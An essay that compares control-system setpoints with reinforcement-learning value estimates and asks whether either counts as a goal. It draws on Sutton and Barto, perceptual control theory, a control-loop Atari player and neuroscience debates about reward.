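# Value estimates and setpoints: can an evaluation be a goal?

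## What a setpoint is and what a value estimate is

A setpoint is the level at which a controller works to keep some quantity, such as the 20 degrees set on a thermostat. A value estimate is a learner's current guess at how much reward will follow from a situation, such as a game program's estimate of its chance of winning from the current position. Both are numbers inside a machine that affect what it does next. Most people would readily call the setpoint a goal, since the thermostat heats a cold room because the room is not yet at 20 degrees. It is less clear whether a value estimate is a goal. A program that rates one position 0.8 and another 0.5, and moves to the higher-rated one, seems to be pursuing something, but each number grades a position and doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about. Whether a state whose role is to grade things can also be a goal depends partly on what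 "goal" means and partly on how the two mechanisms work. It is easier to begin with the mechanisms.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat is a feedback controller, meaning it acts on the world according to what it measures there. A sensor reads the temperature. The controller holds the setpoint, which engineers also call the reference value or reference signal; *Automatic Control* (Hägglund, 2021), a set of lecture notes from Lund University, treats the names as interchangeable. A comparator subtracts the reading, y, from the setpoint, r, to give the control error, e = r − y, so a positive error means the room is too cold. The controller turns the error into a command to the heater, the heater warms the room, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. Anything other than the heater that would change the temperature if the controller did nothing, such as a frosty night or a roomful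 of guests, is a disturbance.

The simplest controller of this kind applies full heat when the error is positive and no heat when it is negative. It works well when the room is far from the setpoint but badly when it is close, because it keeps switching between the two settings. Hägglund compares it to driving a car with a pedal that allows only full gas or no gas, which gives the right average speed but a poor ride. A proportional controller avoids this switching by making the heat proportional to the error.

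Suppose the setpoint is 20, the room is at 17, and each step of heating removes half of the error. The error is 3, so the room rises by 1.5 to 18.5. Now the error is 1.5, so the room rises to 19.25, then to about 19.6, and so on. The controller needs only one subtraction and one multiplication per step, and it never works out how long the heating will take or whether a warm room is worth the fuel.

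Now suppose the room loses one degree to the cold at every step. Starting again from 17, the heater adds 1.5 and the cold removes 1, which gives 17.5. The next readings are 17.75 and about 17.9, and the temperature levels off at 18. There the error is 2, so the heater adds half of that, 1 degree, which replaces the degree lost to the cold. A room that started at 20 would fall to 19, then 18.5, and also settle at 18. The controller is working as designed, but it can produce steady heat only while there is a steady error.

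The shortfall equals the disturbance divided by the gain (the fraction of the error that each step corrects), so here it is 1 / 0.5 = 2 degrees. A gain of 0.8 would leave the room at 18.75. Raising the gain without limit doesn't solve the problem, because it brings back the two-setting controller and its oscillations. The usual remedy is integral action, which adds to the heater's command a term proportional to the sum of all past errors. While any error remains, that sum keeps changing and so does the heat, so the room can settle only when the error is zero. In the example, the accumulated term eventually supplies the missing degree by itself, and the room stays at 20 while the comparator's output is zero.

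The setpoint is the number from which the comparator subtracts the reading, which can differ from the level where the system settles. In the proportionally controlled room, the setpoint is 20 but the temperature settles at 18, so somebody who logged only the temperature would wrongly write down 18 as the target. If the dial is turned to 22, the room settles at 20. If the night gets colder, the room's temperature falls even though the dial setting hasn't changed.

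### The value of a state

The game player comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), introduces the idea with a program that learns tic-tac-toe against a fallible opponent. The program keeps a table with one number for every possible board. It plays X, so boards with three Xs in a row get 1. Lost or drawn boards get 0, and every other board starts at 0.5. To move, the program looks up the boards it could reach and usually picks the one with the highest number, but it occasionally moves at random to visit boards it would otherwise never see. After each non-random move, it shifts the earlier board's number a little towards the later board's number.

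Against a fixed opponent, the numbers converge on the true probabilities of winning, provided the shifts get smaller at a suitable rate. The program even learns to set traps several moves deep without modeling the opponent or searching through sequences of future positions. The winning boards score 1, but nothing in the table marks a particular board as the one to reach.

The general theory needs a few more terms. A state is the information about its surroundings on which the agent acts, here the board. A policy is the rule by which it chooses actions: for each state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. At every step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

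G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and determines how far ahead the agent's successes and failures matter.

The value of a state s under a policy π is the return to expect from it:

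Vπ(s) = E[G], starting in s and following π from then on

E stands for the average over all random outcomes, both in the environment and in the policy itself. The action value is the expected return from taking a given action in a state and following the policy afterwards. The value function gives every state its value, and a value estimate is a learner's approximation to that function.

A state's value depends on the agent's policy as well as on the rewards. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a grid of 25 squares on which an agent wanders at random. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Leaving a special square A gives 10 and moves the agent to a square from which it will probably hit the edge. Leaving another, B, gives 5 and moves it somewhere safer. Under this random policy, with γ at 0.9, A's value is 8.8, less than its immediate reward of 10, while B's is 5.3, slightly more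 than its immediate reward of 5. If the agent instead walked straight back to A every time, A's value would be higher, even though the rewards would be the same.

A value estimate also differs from a setpoint in its units. A thermostat's setpoint is in degrees, like the thermometer reading, so the comparator can subtract one from the other at any moment. A value estimate is in units of future reward, and no sensor can yet measure the return it predicts, because most of that return has not happened.

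How, then, can a learner correct such a number before the game is over? Temporal-difference learning does it by comparing each estimate with the next one. The method rests on the Bellman equation, according to which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows, averaged over what may follow. An estimate made one step later already contains one real reward and knowledge of where the agent has landed, so it is usually the better informed of the two. The learner moves the old estimate part of the way towards it:

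V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state, α is the step size, and the bracketed term is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the current estimate is 0.5, the next state's estimate is 0.8, the reward is 0, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The better-informed figure is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. A tenth of that is 0.022, which makes the new estimate 0.522. If the same step recurred with the other numbers unchanged, the estimate would rise to about 0.542 and eventually approach 0.72. The gap shrinks by a fixed fraction each time, as it did in the heated room, but here the correction changes the estimate, not the board.

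Temporal-difference learning can also reach a different answer from plain averaging. Sutton and Barto give an example with eight recorded runs and no discount. State B occurs in all eight runs, and the reward after B is 1 in six of them and 0 in the other two. State A occurs in only one run, where it leads to B without reward and the run then ends with 0. Averaging the returns that followed A gives it a value of 0. Temporal-difference updates, repeated over the same records until they settle, give it 0.75, because A led to B and B is worth 0.75. If the future depends only on the current state, 0.75 is the better forecast, even though it fits the one recorded visit to A worse.

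The tic-tac-toe program uses its value table to choose moves directly, by picking the best-rated board. Many other systems separate choosing from evaluating. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their long-term consequences. The actor may be a neural network that maps a state to probabilities over actions. The critic affects behaviour by changing the actor. The actor draws an action, the critic scores it, and the learning rule adjusts the network to favour that action in proportion to the score. The critic must then revise its estimates, because the policy it was evaluating has changed.

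The word "critic" goes back to a 1973 paper by Widrow, Gupta and Maitra, who contrasted learning with a critic and learning with a teacher. A teacher supplies the right answer, while a critic only judges the answer given. Sutton and Barto, who took the term from them, point out that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour, and that evolutionary methods can search for good policies without estimating the value of any state. An agent can therefore act without a value function, though one is useful for learning, whereas a feedback loop needs a setpoint, explicit or built into the hardware, to have an error to act on.

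### Following a reference and seeking a maximum

The link between purpose and feedback became a scientific thesis during the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between a current state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to turn this idea into a general classification of behaviour, meant to cover machines, animals and people.

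Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they meant a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A torpedo that homes on its target has a goal in this sense, but a clock does not, because its running, though orderly, leads to no final condition. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the remaining error. This excludes a snake's strike at a frog, which may be over too quickly for any correction on the way. They also described how such control breaks down. If a machine chasing a moving light overshoots badly, it will swing back too far, then further still, and finally miss. They saw the same growing oscillation in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose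 hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

The three men deliberately studied inputs and outputs and left internal structure aside, so their account does not quite claim that goals are setpoints. For them, the torpedo's goal is the condition of reaching the ship, and they make no claim that the torpedo stores a number representing it. Perceptual control theory later took the further step, in psychology, of putting the goal inside the system as the reference signal of a loop.

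Value functions also came from control engineering, by another route. In the mid-1950s, Richard Bellman and others worked on controllers that minimise or maximise some measure of a system's behaviour over time, and Sutton and Barto trace the value function to the "optimal return function" they used. Little of this work involved learning, which came from the psychology of trial and error. One of the people who brought trial-and-error learning back into AI research did so by attacking the idea that living things seek a steady state.

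The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the term homeostasis for the condition in which a body's essential variables hold steady at levels compatible with life. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby concluded that homeostasis was the goal of much, perhaps all, normal adult behaviour. Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, a report for a US Air Force laboratory, proposed that it is only a subgoal. According to this theory, the primary goal of a living system is heterostasis, the condition in which some internal variable is at its maximum. Animals work hard to stay warm and fed because they cannot reach or keep that maximum without homeostasis, though homeostasis alone is not enough. Survival therefore looks less central than it did in the homeostatic theory.

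Klopf built the theory from single nerve cells. He equated excitation with pleasure and inhibition with pain, and supposed that each neuron changes its connections to maximise the excitation it receives minus the inhibition. These changes depend on what input arrives in the few seconds after the neuron fires. If more excitation arrives, the excitatory connections that helped to make it fire grow stronger. If inhibition arrives, the inhibitory connections grow stronger.

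Klopf argued for this partly by analogy: societies resemble nervous systems, and the people who make up societies are hedonists, so perhaps neurons are too. He conceded that this reasoning was less than rigorous and rested his case on experiments in neurophysiology and conditioning that the model seemed to explain. That is thin biological support for such a sweeping claim. The theory matters here for its concept of goal-seeking, which involves no fixed target level. The maximum moves as the environment changes, so even an organism that stayed at its maximum would not be in a steady state, and Klopf expected living systems to reach it rarely or never. He still used the old vocabulary, however, defining "to seek a goal" as converging, by means of feedback, toward a particular state of the system.

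Klopf's neurons contain no value function in the modern sense; they respond to what arrives within seconds. Sutton and Barto make the same point, and judge that Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluations of positions by comparing successive ones, was closer to temporal-difference learning. But they credit Klopf with seeing that learning research, by concentrating on labelled examples, had lost sight of the drive to get some result out of the environment. They dedicated their book to his memory. By 1981 they had combined trial-and-error learning with temporal-difference learning in the actor–critic design, which they and Charles Anderson applied to balancing a pole on a moving cart.

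In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (1992), Sutton, Barto and Williams divided control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the controller has to make an output match a reference level or follow a reference path. In optimal control, it has to make some measure of the system's whole behaviour as large or as small as possible. They put reinforcement learning in the second class. They argued that tracking requires somebody to know the right reference already, and that finding it is often the hardest part of the job. For example, a designer may not be able to specify in advance how each limb of a two-legged robot should move, but can much more easily specify that the robot should go forward, keep its balance and not damage itself.

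The division is loose. They described the measure in optimal control as one "not necessarily defined in terms of a reference level", so some measures can be defined that way. But the division is still a fair guide to how the two fields work. Vernade and colleagues use a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, as their example. A control engineer gives each joint a path of angles to follow and designs a controller that keeps to it when friction or weight changes. A reinforcement learner gets a score for speed instead of a path.

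A single system can also use both approaches. In the same tutorial, a learner makes the robot's high-level decisions while a tracking controller handles the joints. Sutton and Barto give a chemical example in which the learner chooses target temperatures and stirring rates for a vat of bacteria, lower-level controllers attain those targets, and the reward is the rate at which the vat yields its product. The learner in that example estimates the value of setpoints, among other things.

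### What people ask of a goal

None of this settles which of these quantities should be called a goal. Writers often set four requirements for a goal, though rarely all four at once.

One feature of a goal is that it steers action. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes having a goal as having a mental state that orients behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it and away from what is not. A familiar laboratory test for this is to move the water in a maze and see whether a briefly trained rat stops going to the old place. If it does, experimenters take that as evidence that the rat represented the water as a goal. If it keeps going there, they attribute the behaviour to habit.

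A goal is also supposed to specify what the agent is aiming at. In an example from the same paper, a rat might be after a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, or after the big yellow cheese and a small pink one. The two goals overlap but produce different behaviour. A number that rose whenever things were going well would not seem to distinguish them. A setpoint easily meets this requirement, at least for simple quantities, since 20 degrees is a temperature that a room can have.

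A goal should also persist while the means of reaching it change and while the agent gets better or worse at using them. Someone walking to the station who finds the bridge closed takes another street and still intends to get there. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a protocol that scores AI agents on a version of this persistence. It rates how far a system keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to divert it. A purely reactive system gets 0, and one that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect gets 1.

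Finally, an agent can meet a goal or miss it, as the homing torpedo can hit or miss the ship. *A Matter of Time* (2026) applies the idea to living things, where the organism's continued existence defines success and failure.

Accounts differ on which of these a goal requires. Rosenblueth and colleagues included a final condition in their definition, so a goal must be possible to meet. Klopf called the maximum an organism's primary goal but doubted that the organism would ever reach it. Sutton and Barto go further with their reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. On that reading, a goal needs no final condition. *A Matter of Time* adds a requirement that is not among the four, that a goal in the most basic sense arise from the system's own effort to keep itself going. This would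 disqualify the thermostat, because a person sets its target. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that the matter has an objective answer, and criticises both tests of behaviour and tests for an internal mechanism.

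## The view that goals are reference signals

William Powers set out perceptual control theory most fully in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. He held that an organism's goals are the reference signals in its feedback loops, and that an experimenter can identify them objectively. On this view a value estimate is not a goal, because it specifies no condition for the agent to bring about.

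### Controlling perception

The theory starts from a puzzle about purpose that Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, takes from the psychologist William James. James compared iron filings moving towards a magnet with Romeo moving towards Juliet. A card placed in front of the magnet stops the filings, but Romeo finds a way past a wall. His end stays the same while his path varies, but James could not explain how an end that lies in the future guides what Romeo does now. According to control theory, Romeo already has a reference for how far away Juliet should be, and the gap between that and the distance he perceives drives his movements.

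Marken describes the loop with two equations, which in simplified form are:

output = K × (r − p)

p = output + d

Here r is the reference, p the perception, d the disturbance, and K the factor by which the system amplifies the error. Both equations hold at once because the output and the perception affect each other. Together they give p = (K × r + d) / (K + 1), which is close to r when K is large.

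Suppose a room's temperature equals the outside temperature plus the warmth the heater adds, with a reference of 20 and a K of 99. When it is −10 outside, the room settles at 19.7 and the heater adds 29.7 degrees. When it is −20 outside, the room settles at 19.6 and the heater adds 39.6 degrees. The 10-degree drop outside raises the heating by 9.9 degrees and cools the room by only 0.1.

This is why the theory's followers say that organisms control their inputs rather than their outputs. The output has to vary with every disturbance to keep the input steady. Yin (2013) argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that psychologists who look for laws connecting stimulus and response are therefore misled by an illusion. When somebody holds an umbrella upright in a gusty wind, a recording would show the arm muscles following the wind closely, even though no pathway in the nervous system turns gusts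 into contractions. The wind and the arm both push on the umbrella, and the correlation disappears as soon as the person stops trying to keep it upright.

Many references change from moment to moment. In Powers's theory, these changes come from higher loops, which act by setting the references of lower ones. Yin gives the example of holding a hot cup. A loop in the spinal cord pulls the hand away from excessive heat. A higher loop, whose reference might be "do not drop this cup", raises the amount of heat that the withdrawal loop tolerates. A still higher loop may have the reference "do not embarrass yourself". A higher loop cannot drive the muscles directly, because the lower loop would register an error and cancel the movement.

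Yin also thinks it matters that an animal's references belong to the animal, whereas a thermostat's reference is set by a person. Yin accuses Wiener of missing this difference, because Wiener's diagrams place the comparator outside the organism, which then merely responds to an error that reaches it from the environment.

Even on this view, having a reference is not enough for goal-directed action. The loop that makes people sweat has a reference for body temperature, but it can respond to an error only by sweating. If an experimenter arranged for sweating to heat the room, the body would go on sweating. Pigeons were similarly rigid in an experiment where they learned to peck at a light that came on before food arrived. They kept pecking after the experimenter changed the rules so that each peck cancelled the food. Yin reserves "goal-directed" for behaviour in which the same error can lead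 to different actions, even opposite ones, as when a person who wants to get through a door tries pulling after pushing has failed. This requires a hierarchy with several lower loops to switch between.

### The disturbance test

If references are internal, an observer needs a way to discover them, and the theory's method is the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which quantity the organism is controlling, predicts how a disturbance would change that quantity if the organism did nothing, applies the disturbance, and checks whether the predicted change occurs. If the organism systematically resists the change, that is evidence that it is controlling the quantity.

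The test can separate a purpose from a side effect. Yin imagines a man carrying a sofa from a truck to his living room and getting tired. Somebody offers to carry it for him. If he wanted to get tired, he would refuse. If he wants the sofa in the living room, he will accept, but he will object if the helper starts carrying it back to the truck.

Yin's laboratory ran a version of the test on six hungry rats that pressed a lever for food pellets. The experimenters guessed that the rats control the rate at which pellets arrive. They raised the average number of presses per pellet from five to ten and then to 20, with the exact number varying at random. A rat that kept pressing at its old rate would have lost half its food at each change, but the rats pressed faster and the rate of pellet delivery stayed roughly constant. Yin concludes that the rats were defending a preferred rate of food, which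 they can do as long as they can press fast enough.

He adds that theories of reinforcement cannot explain the result, because they predict that rats will press less when each press earns less food. A theory in which each pellet strengthens the habit of pressing does predict this, but a reward maximiser need not press less. Suppose that a rat gets reward only from the first three pellets in each minute, and that pressing takes almost no effort. Its best policy is to press 15, 30 and 60 times a minute at the three ratios, which also keeps the food constant. A follower of Powers could answer that the limit of three pellets is itself a setpoint. But the experiment shows only that the rats keep their food intake constant, which several kinds of mechanism could produce.

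### Playing Atari without training

We can be more certain how a system works when someone has built it. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021) describes a program made of control loops that plays two video games researchers often use to test reinforcement learners. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Pong is a simple form of table tennis against the computer.

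The program stacks four loops. The top loop measures the distance between the paddle and the ball, and its reference is zero. Its error sets the reference for the paddle's direction of movement. The error in direction sets the reference for the paddle's position, and the error in position sets the reference for pressing the left or right button. The error in the button loop determines how often the program presses the button. Gulrez and Mansell gave every loop a gain of 1 to avoid assuming anything about the best settings. Ordinary image-processing software finds the ball and the paddle on the screen. None of the four loops takes the score as an input.

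The program's best score at Breakout was 862, two points short of the human world record. Gulrez and Mansell list other learners for comparison, including DQN, which estimates action values from the screen image. DQN scored 401 after 10 million frames of training, and the best learner on the list scored just over 600 after 200 million. At Pong, the program's best score was 18 in a version of the game that skips frames, while most of the learners reached the maximum of 21. Without the skipping, the program won every game with 21.

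The Breakout comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the program's score of 862 was its best in 500 games. Its average was somewhat above 400, about level with DQN, which is still remarkable for a program that had never played before.

It also shows that a system can pursue something without estimating the value of anything. The reference steers the program's actions and specifies a state of affairs, in which the paddle is where the ball is. The reference stays the same however the ball moves, and the program can meet it or miss it.

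But Gulrez and Mansell already knew that keeping the paddle with the ball is the way to score, while the learners had to discover this from the pixels and the score. Sutton, Barto and Williams objected to tracking in general because somebody has to know the right reference in advance. Suppose the rules changed so that a player scored by letting the ball past. A reinforcement learner would eventually learn to let it through, but the control program would keep returning it. A follower of Powers can accept this, because winning was the programmers' goal. The program's goal was to keep the distance between the paddle and the ball at zero, and it still does that.

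### Setpoints in place of reward

People also pursue goals that no programmer has given them, such as climbing a mountain. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) propose that people acquire setpoints for these goals too. The paper begins with a difficulty in applying reinforcement learning to animals. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature gives an animal a score for the consequences of its actions. The animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and must work out for itself what they are worth.

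They solve this by starting from the desired state. A person represents where they are and where they want to be on several dimensions at once, such as thirst, savings and professional status, and acts to shorten the distance. Reward is the amount by which the distance has shrunk, an idea they take from homeostatic reinforcement learning. In the standard theory, goals instead "emerge as a by-product of policies" that maximise expected reward, and the agent does not compute with them. For example, an observer may say that a chess program was trying to win a rook, although the program only compared expected returns.

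Juechems and Summerfield think their account also makes hard choices more manageable. A school student who chose a career by maximising reward would have to search an impossibly large number of futures. On their account, she settles on becoming a lawyer and works back from that goal to law school, her exams, and whether to see her friends tonight.

Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even when customers were plentiful and fares were high. This looks more like meeting a setpoint than maximising income. Juechems also ran an experiment in which participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned the same as two of each. Brain scans showed that activity in one frontal region tracked the imbalance, and activity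 in another tracked how far each choice corrected it. This experiment is harder to interpret because the pay rule made balance profitable, so somebody who only wanted money would also have kept the numbers level. Juechems and Summerfield warn that turning both animals into money limits what the study can show. They also don't claim that every action serves a setpoint. For example, hungry animals will drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value, and people take another bite of dessert when they are full.

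More radically, Eli Sennesh, a computational neuroscientist, has proposed replacing value functions with reference trajectories, which are paths of desired states over time. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, argue that a fixed setpoint is wrong for much of the body. A dodgeball player's muscles need more blood, but the reflex that steadies blood pressure would slow her heart as the pressure rose. The brain therefore shifts the reflex's whole response curve to suit the demand. Physiologists call such anticipatory regulation allostasis. In this framework, the animal pursues its reference trajectory rather than reward. Reward is evidence that it has been following the trajectory, and cost is evidence that it has strayed.

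Sennesh summed up the proposal as "abolish the value function" in October 2025, at the first in a series of reinforcement learning debates organised by Hadi Vafaii at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *RL Debates 1*, Sensorimotor AI's summary of the session, Sennesh wanted to stop treating reward as a substance to maximise and instead think about minimising the distance to an optimal trajectory.

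In the final debate, in January 2026, Sennesh argued, according to Sensorimotor AI's account, that the standard reward function rests on an existence proof. The proof shows that if an agent's choices are coherent, they maximise some function, but it does not show which function or how a brain could compute it. An experimenter can do little with a quantity known only to be higher when behaviour is better.

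Adam Lowet, a neuroscientist, replied that engineers do build value functions, with astonishing success, and that doing so helps explain learning as well as choice. In November he had presented his work on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 4* (2025) describes this work as causal evidence that the brain computes a full probability distribution of value. If so, it would be odd for neuroscience to discard the concept of value, though an animal might track value without having it as a goal. But Lowet, like several other debaters, guessed that standard reinforcement learning explains only 10 to 20 per cent of biological behaviour.

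Sennesh then suggested that a foraging animal's brain estimates its net energy gain per unit of time. Vafaii remarked that this sounded like a value function, and Sennesh admitted he was being hypocritical. He accepted a critic as long as it computed something with physical units. The 2022 paper already included a value function. Its model scores how well the body can currently respond to disturbances, projects those scores into the future to form a value function, and uses the anticipated needs to set the reference trajectory. The slogan therefore overstates the theory, which even allows designs in which an evaluator picks the setpoint.

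In the final debate, Sennesh objected to Vafaii's proposal that all the theories might be about minimising prediction errors of different kinds. He called it empty because one can describe any stable system as moving downhill on some function, and the hard work is finding out which function. The same objection applies to his own side's claim that an animal minimises its distance to an optimal trajectory, which means little until somebody has identified the trajectory.

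### Feedback without a comparator

The brain may not have references where the theory predicts them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Re SMTM*, gives the example of a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that help control hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while one hormone from a full gut and another from fat cells inhibit them. When active, they influence pain tolerance, reduce the energy the body uses to produce heat, and make eating more attractive. Byrnes has no doubt that this is feedback control, but he finds a setpoint, a comparator and an error signal there only in a loose sense. Several signals raise or lower the neurons' activity, and none of them is obviously the reference.

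Some control loops in the body do have the textbook parts. When blood pressure rises, sensors in the neck signal to the brainstem. According to Yin, certain neurons there have a built-in firing rate that serves as the reference. Blood sugar seems to be different. Sennesh and colleagues review evidence that the body does not hold it at any stored level. Glucagon, the hormone that releases sugar into the blood, responds most sharply at about 3.0 millimoles per litre, and insulin, which removes sugar, at about 8.6. Between those levels, blood sugar settles where the flows in and out balance.

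A reservoir can settle in the same way. If a tenth of its water runs out each day and rain adds 100 litres, the volume will settle at 1,000 litres, although nothing in the reservoir represents that figure.

The disturbance test can distinguish the reservoir from a controller, since doubling the rain would double the water. Yin makes a similar point about a pendulum, which swings back with the energy of the push that moved it, whereas an animal resists a disturbance with energy from its food. The test is less helpful for blood sugar, because glucagon and insulin are active responses that use the body's energy, and together they could resist a disturbance firmly without any signal that represents the correct level. Resistance is therefore good evidence that an organism defends a quantity, but weaker evidence that it contains a reference signal.

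Followers of Powers could respond by identifying the goal with the defended level, whatever mechanism defends it. Their view would then be close to that of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who defined goals by behaviour without reference to internal structure, but they would have to give up the claim that a goal is a particular signal inside the organism. If they keep that claim, they may have to accept that a hungry animal has no goal of being fed, at least judging by these neurons.

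Byrnes also points to actions that anticipate a need. He sometimes avoids drinking water so that he won't have to urinate later. His bladder is not full at that moment, so the loop that monitors it has no error to act on. In Yin's account of anticipation, a warning signal comes to shift the reference of a lower loop, as when an animal learns to blink at a sound that precedes a puff of air to the eye. It is less clear how this account would extend to weighing a drink now against an inconvenience in two hours, which seems to require estimating how good or bad the consequences will be. Byrnes thinks the brain makes such estimates. In his model, feedback loops contribute to reward signals, which train the system that chooses actions.

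### Where references come from

Even where there clearly is a reference, something must have set it. In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher De Font-Reaulx (2026) raises this as a regress. Suppose that reward consists in achieving one's goals, as Juechems and Summerfield suggest. People acquire new ultimate goals during their lives, and the natural explanation is that they learn them. But learners need a target to tell improvement from decline, and goals were supposed to provide that target. Juechems and Summerfield themselves call their reasoning circular at this point. They suggest that basic needs may give rise to simple goals, and simple goals to more complex ones, but admit that they do not know how people compute goals.

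In Powers's account, which Yin sets out, each loop gets its reference from the loop above it. The chain ends with the body's essential variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, whose references are inborn. New loops come from a process called reorganisation. When an essential variable departs from its reference, the error causes random changes in the settings of other loops. These changes slow down as the error falls, so an arrangement that happens to work tends to persist.

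Suppose an animal keeps burning its paw. The error sets off random changes, and eventually one of them links some sign of the fire to the movement that withdraws the paw. The animal now pulls back earlier, the burns stop, and the new link stays in place. The animal didn't need a goal of learning to avoid fire.

This stops the regress. The chain of references ends with some that evolution supplied, and random change can produce new arrangements without a target, but the size of the error in the essential variables determines which arrangements survive. That error rises when things get worse for the animal and falls when they get better, so it serves as an evaluation. It is more like a reward with its sign reversed than a value estimate, because it measures a present condition and forecasts nothing. The theory can therefore do without a value function, but it still needs something that grades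 the loops to explain how an animal gets new goals.

The quality of that grading matters. *Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) compares a controller whose reference is fixed with others that adjust their own. In one test, the scores that the controllers received carried no information about the correct answers, but the adaptive controllers still moved their references. The fixed controller had an average cost of 0.682, against 0.688 for a simple adaptive controller and 0.696 for a more cautious design that waits for its evidence to mature. The differences are small, but they show that a system that can change its goals also needs a way to tell when it has no reason to change them.

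Powers's answer allows a goal that started as a means to operate as an end. This matters because an objection from De Font-Reaulx could be extended to Powers. De Font-Reaulx complains that theories that trace all motivation to innate reward signals make science and love mere means to getting more of those signals, and one could say the same of a theory that traces every goal to blood sugar and body temperature. But reorganisation explains how a reference arose, and the loop can work without any record of that history. Once a mathematician has the goal of proving a theorem, the comparator registers that the proof is unfinished, whether or not finishing it would affect the mathematician's blood sugar.

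A hunger striker is a harder case. As the strike goes on, the errors in her essential variables grow, and they should keep disrupting her other loops until she eats. Some strikers do give in, but others have kept to their aim until they died. Perhaps reorganisation is too slow to save them, or perhaps it cannot change a goal of that kind. The Atari program does not show how well reorganisation works, because Gulrez and Mansell left reorganisation for future research. They chose the reference of zero distance themselves, and it is not yet known whether random changes could have found it.

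## The view that the evaluator holds the goal

On one view, an agent's goal lies in its evaluator, the part that scores the options it is considering, and the agent is after whatever scores highly there. The control program that played Breakout pursued a condition its designers had chosen in advance, but a chess player looking for a move usually has no particular position in mind. She thinks of a few moves and plays the one she rates highest, so it seems natural to look for her goal in what makes a move look good to her.

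### Choosing by score

In this argument, the agent represents some options, the evaluator scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. Suppose a route planner knows two ways to a town. The motorway takes 40 minutes and has no sea view. The coast road takes 60 minutes and runs beside the sea for 30 kilometres. An evaluator that deducts a point per minute scores them −40 and −60, so the planner takes the motorway. An evaluator that awards a point per kilometre of sea scores them 0 and 30, so the planner takes the coast road. The map, the list of routes and the rule of taking the top score are the same in both cases. Changing the evaluator is enough to make the planner seek scenery instead of speed, much as turning the dial changes the temperature a thermostat works towards.

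Changing the map, by contrast, changes the planner's route but not its goal. If the motorway closes, the fast planner takes the coast road, then returns to the motorway when it reopens.

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto also have the agent choose actions by value: "We seek actions that bring about states of highest value, not highest reward". Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 5 and leads to a state with a value of 0, while another gives no immediate reward but leads to a state with a value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the two actions score 5 and 9, so the agent gives up the immediate reward. But their reward hypothesis defines the goal as maximizing cumulative reward, so the agent chooses by value in order to get more reward over time.

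The argument also works less well for a learner without a map. If the motorway closes for good, a temporal-difference learner can only lower the value of the junction that leads to it. Its evaluator and route change, but its goal is still to travel fast. A change in a learned evaluator can therefore reflect a new fact about the roads without a change in the goal. The argument works best for agents that represent the world separately from their value estimates.

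### Scores as desires

Steven Byrnes, who found no clear comparator in the neurons that control hunger, thinks that people are agents of this kind. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes an agent with a learned model of the world and a learned value function defined over the concepts in that model. The agent cannot query its reward function about hypothetical cases and has to learn from experience, as when someone rewatches a film and finds it even better. When the agent considers a plan, the value function scores it based on how the agent is thinking of it, and the agent prefers plans with higher scores.

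Byrnes calls these scores desires. He uses the word for anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it has both in mind, from wanting to get out of debt to being unable to resist another cigarette. He avoids "goal" because it suggests a future state and a consistent set of aims, and he doesn't want to assume either.

To explain where the scores come from, he imagines an agent with no desires and a demon that edits its scores. The demon, which stands for the learning rule, sees the reward and the agent's score but understands nothing about the world. If the agent gave a party 10 points and the party brings a reward of −5, the demon marks down whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Together they tend to maximise reward, but the agent alone is after parties, money, or anything else the demon has marked up.

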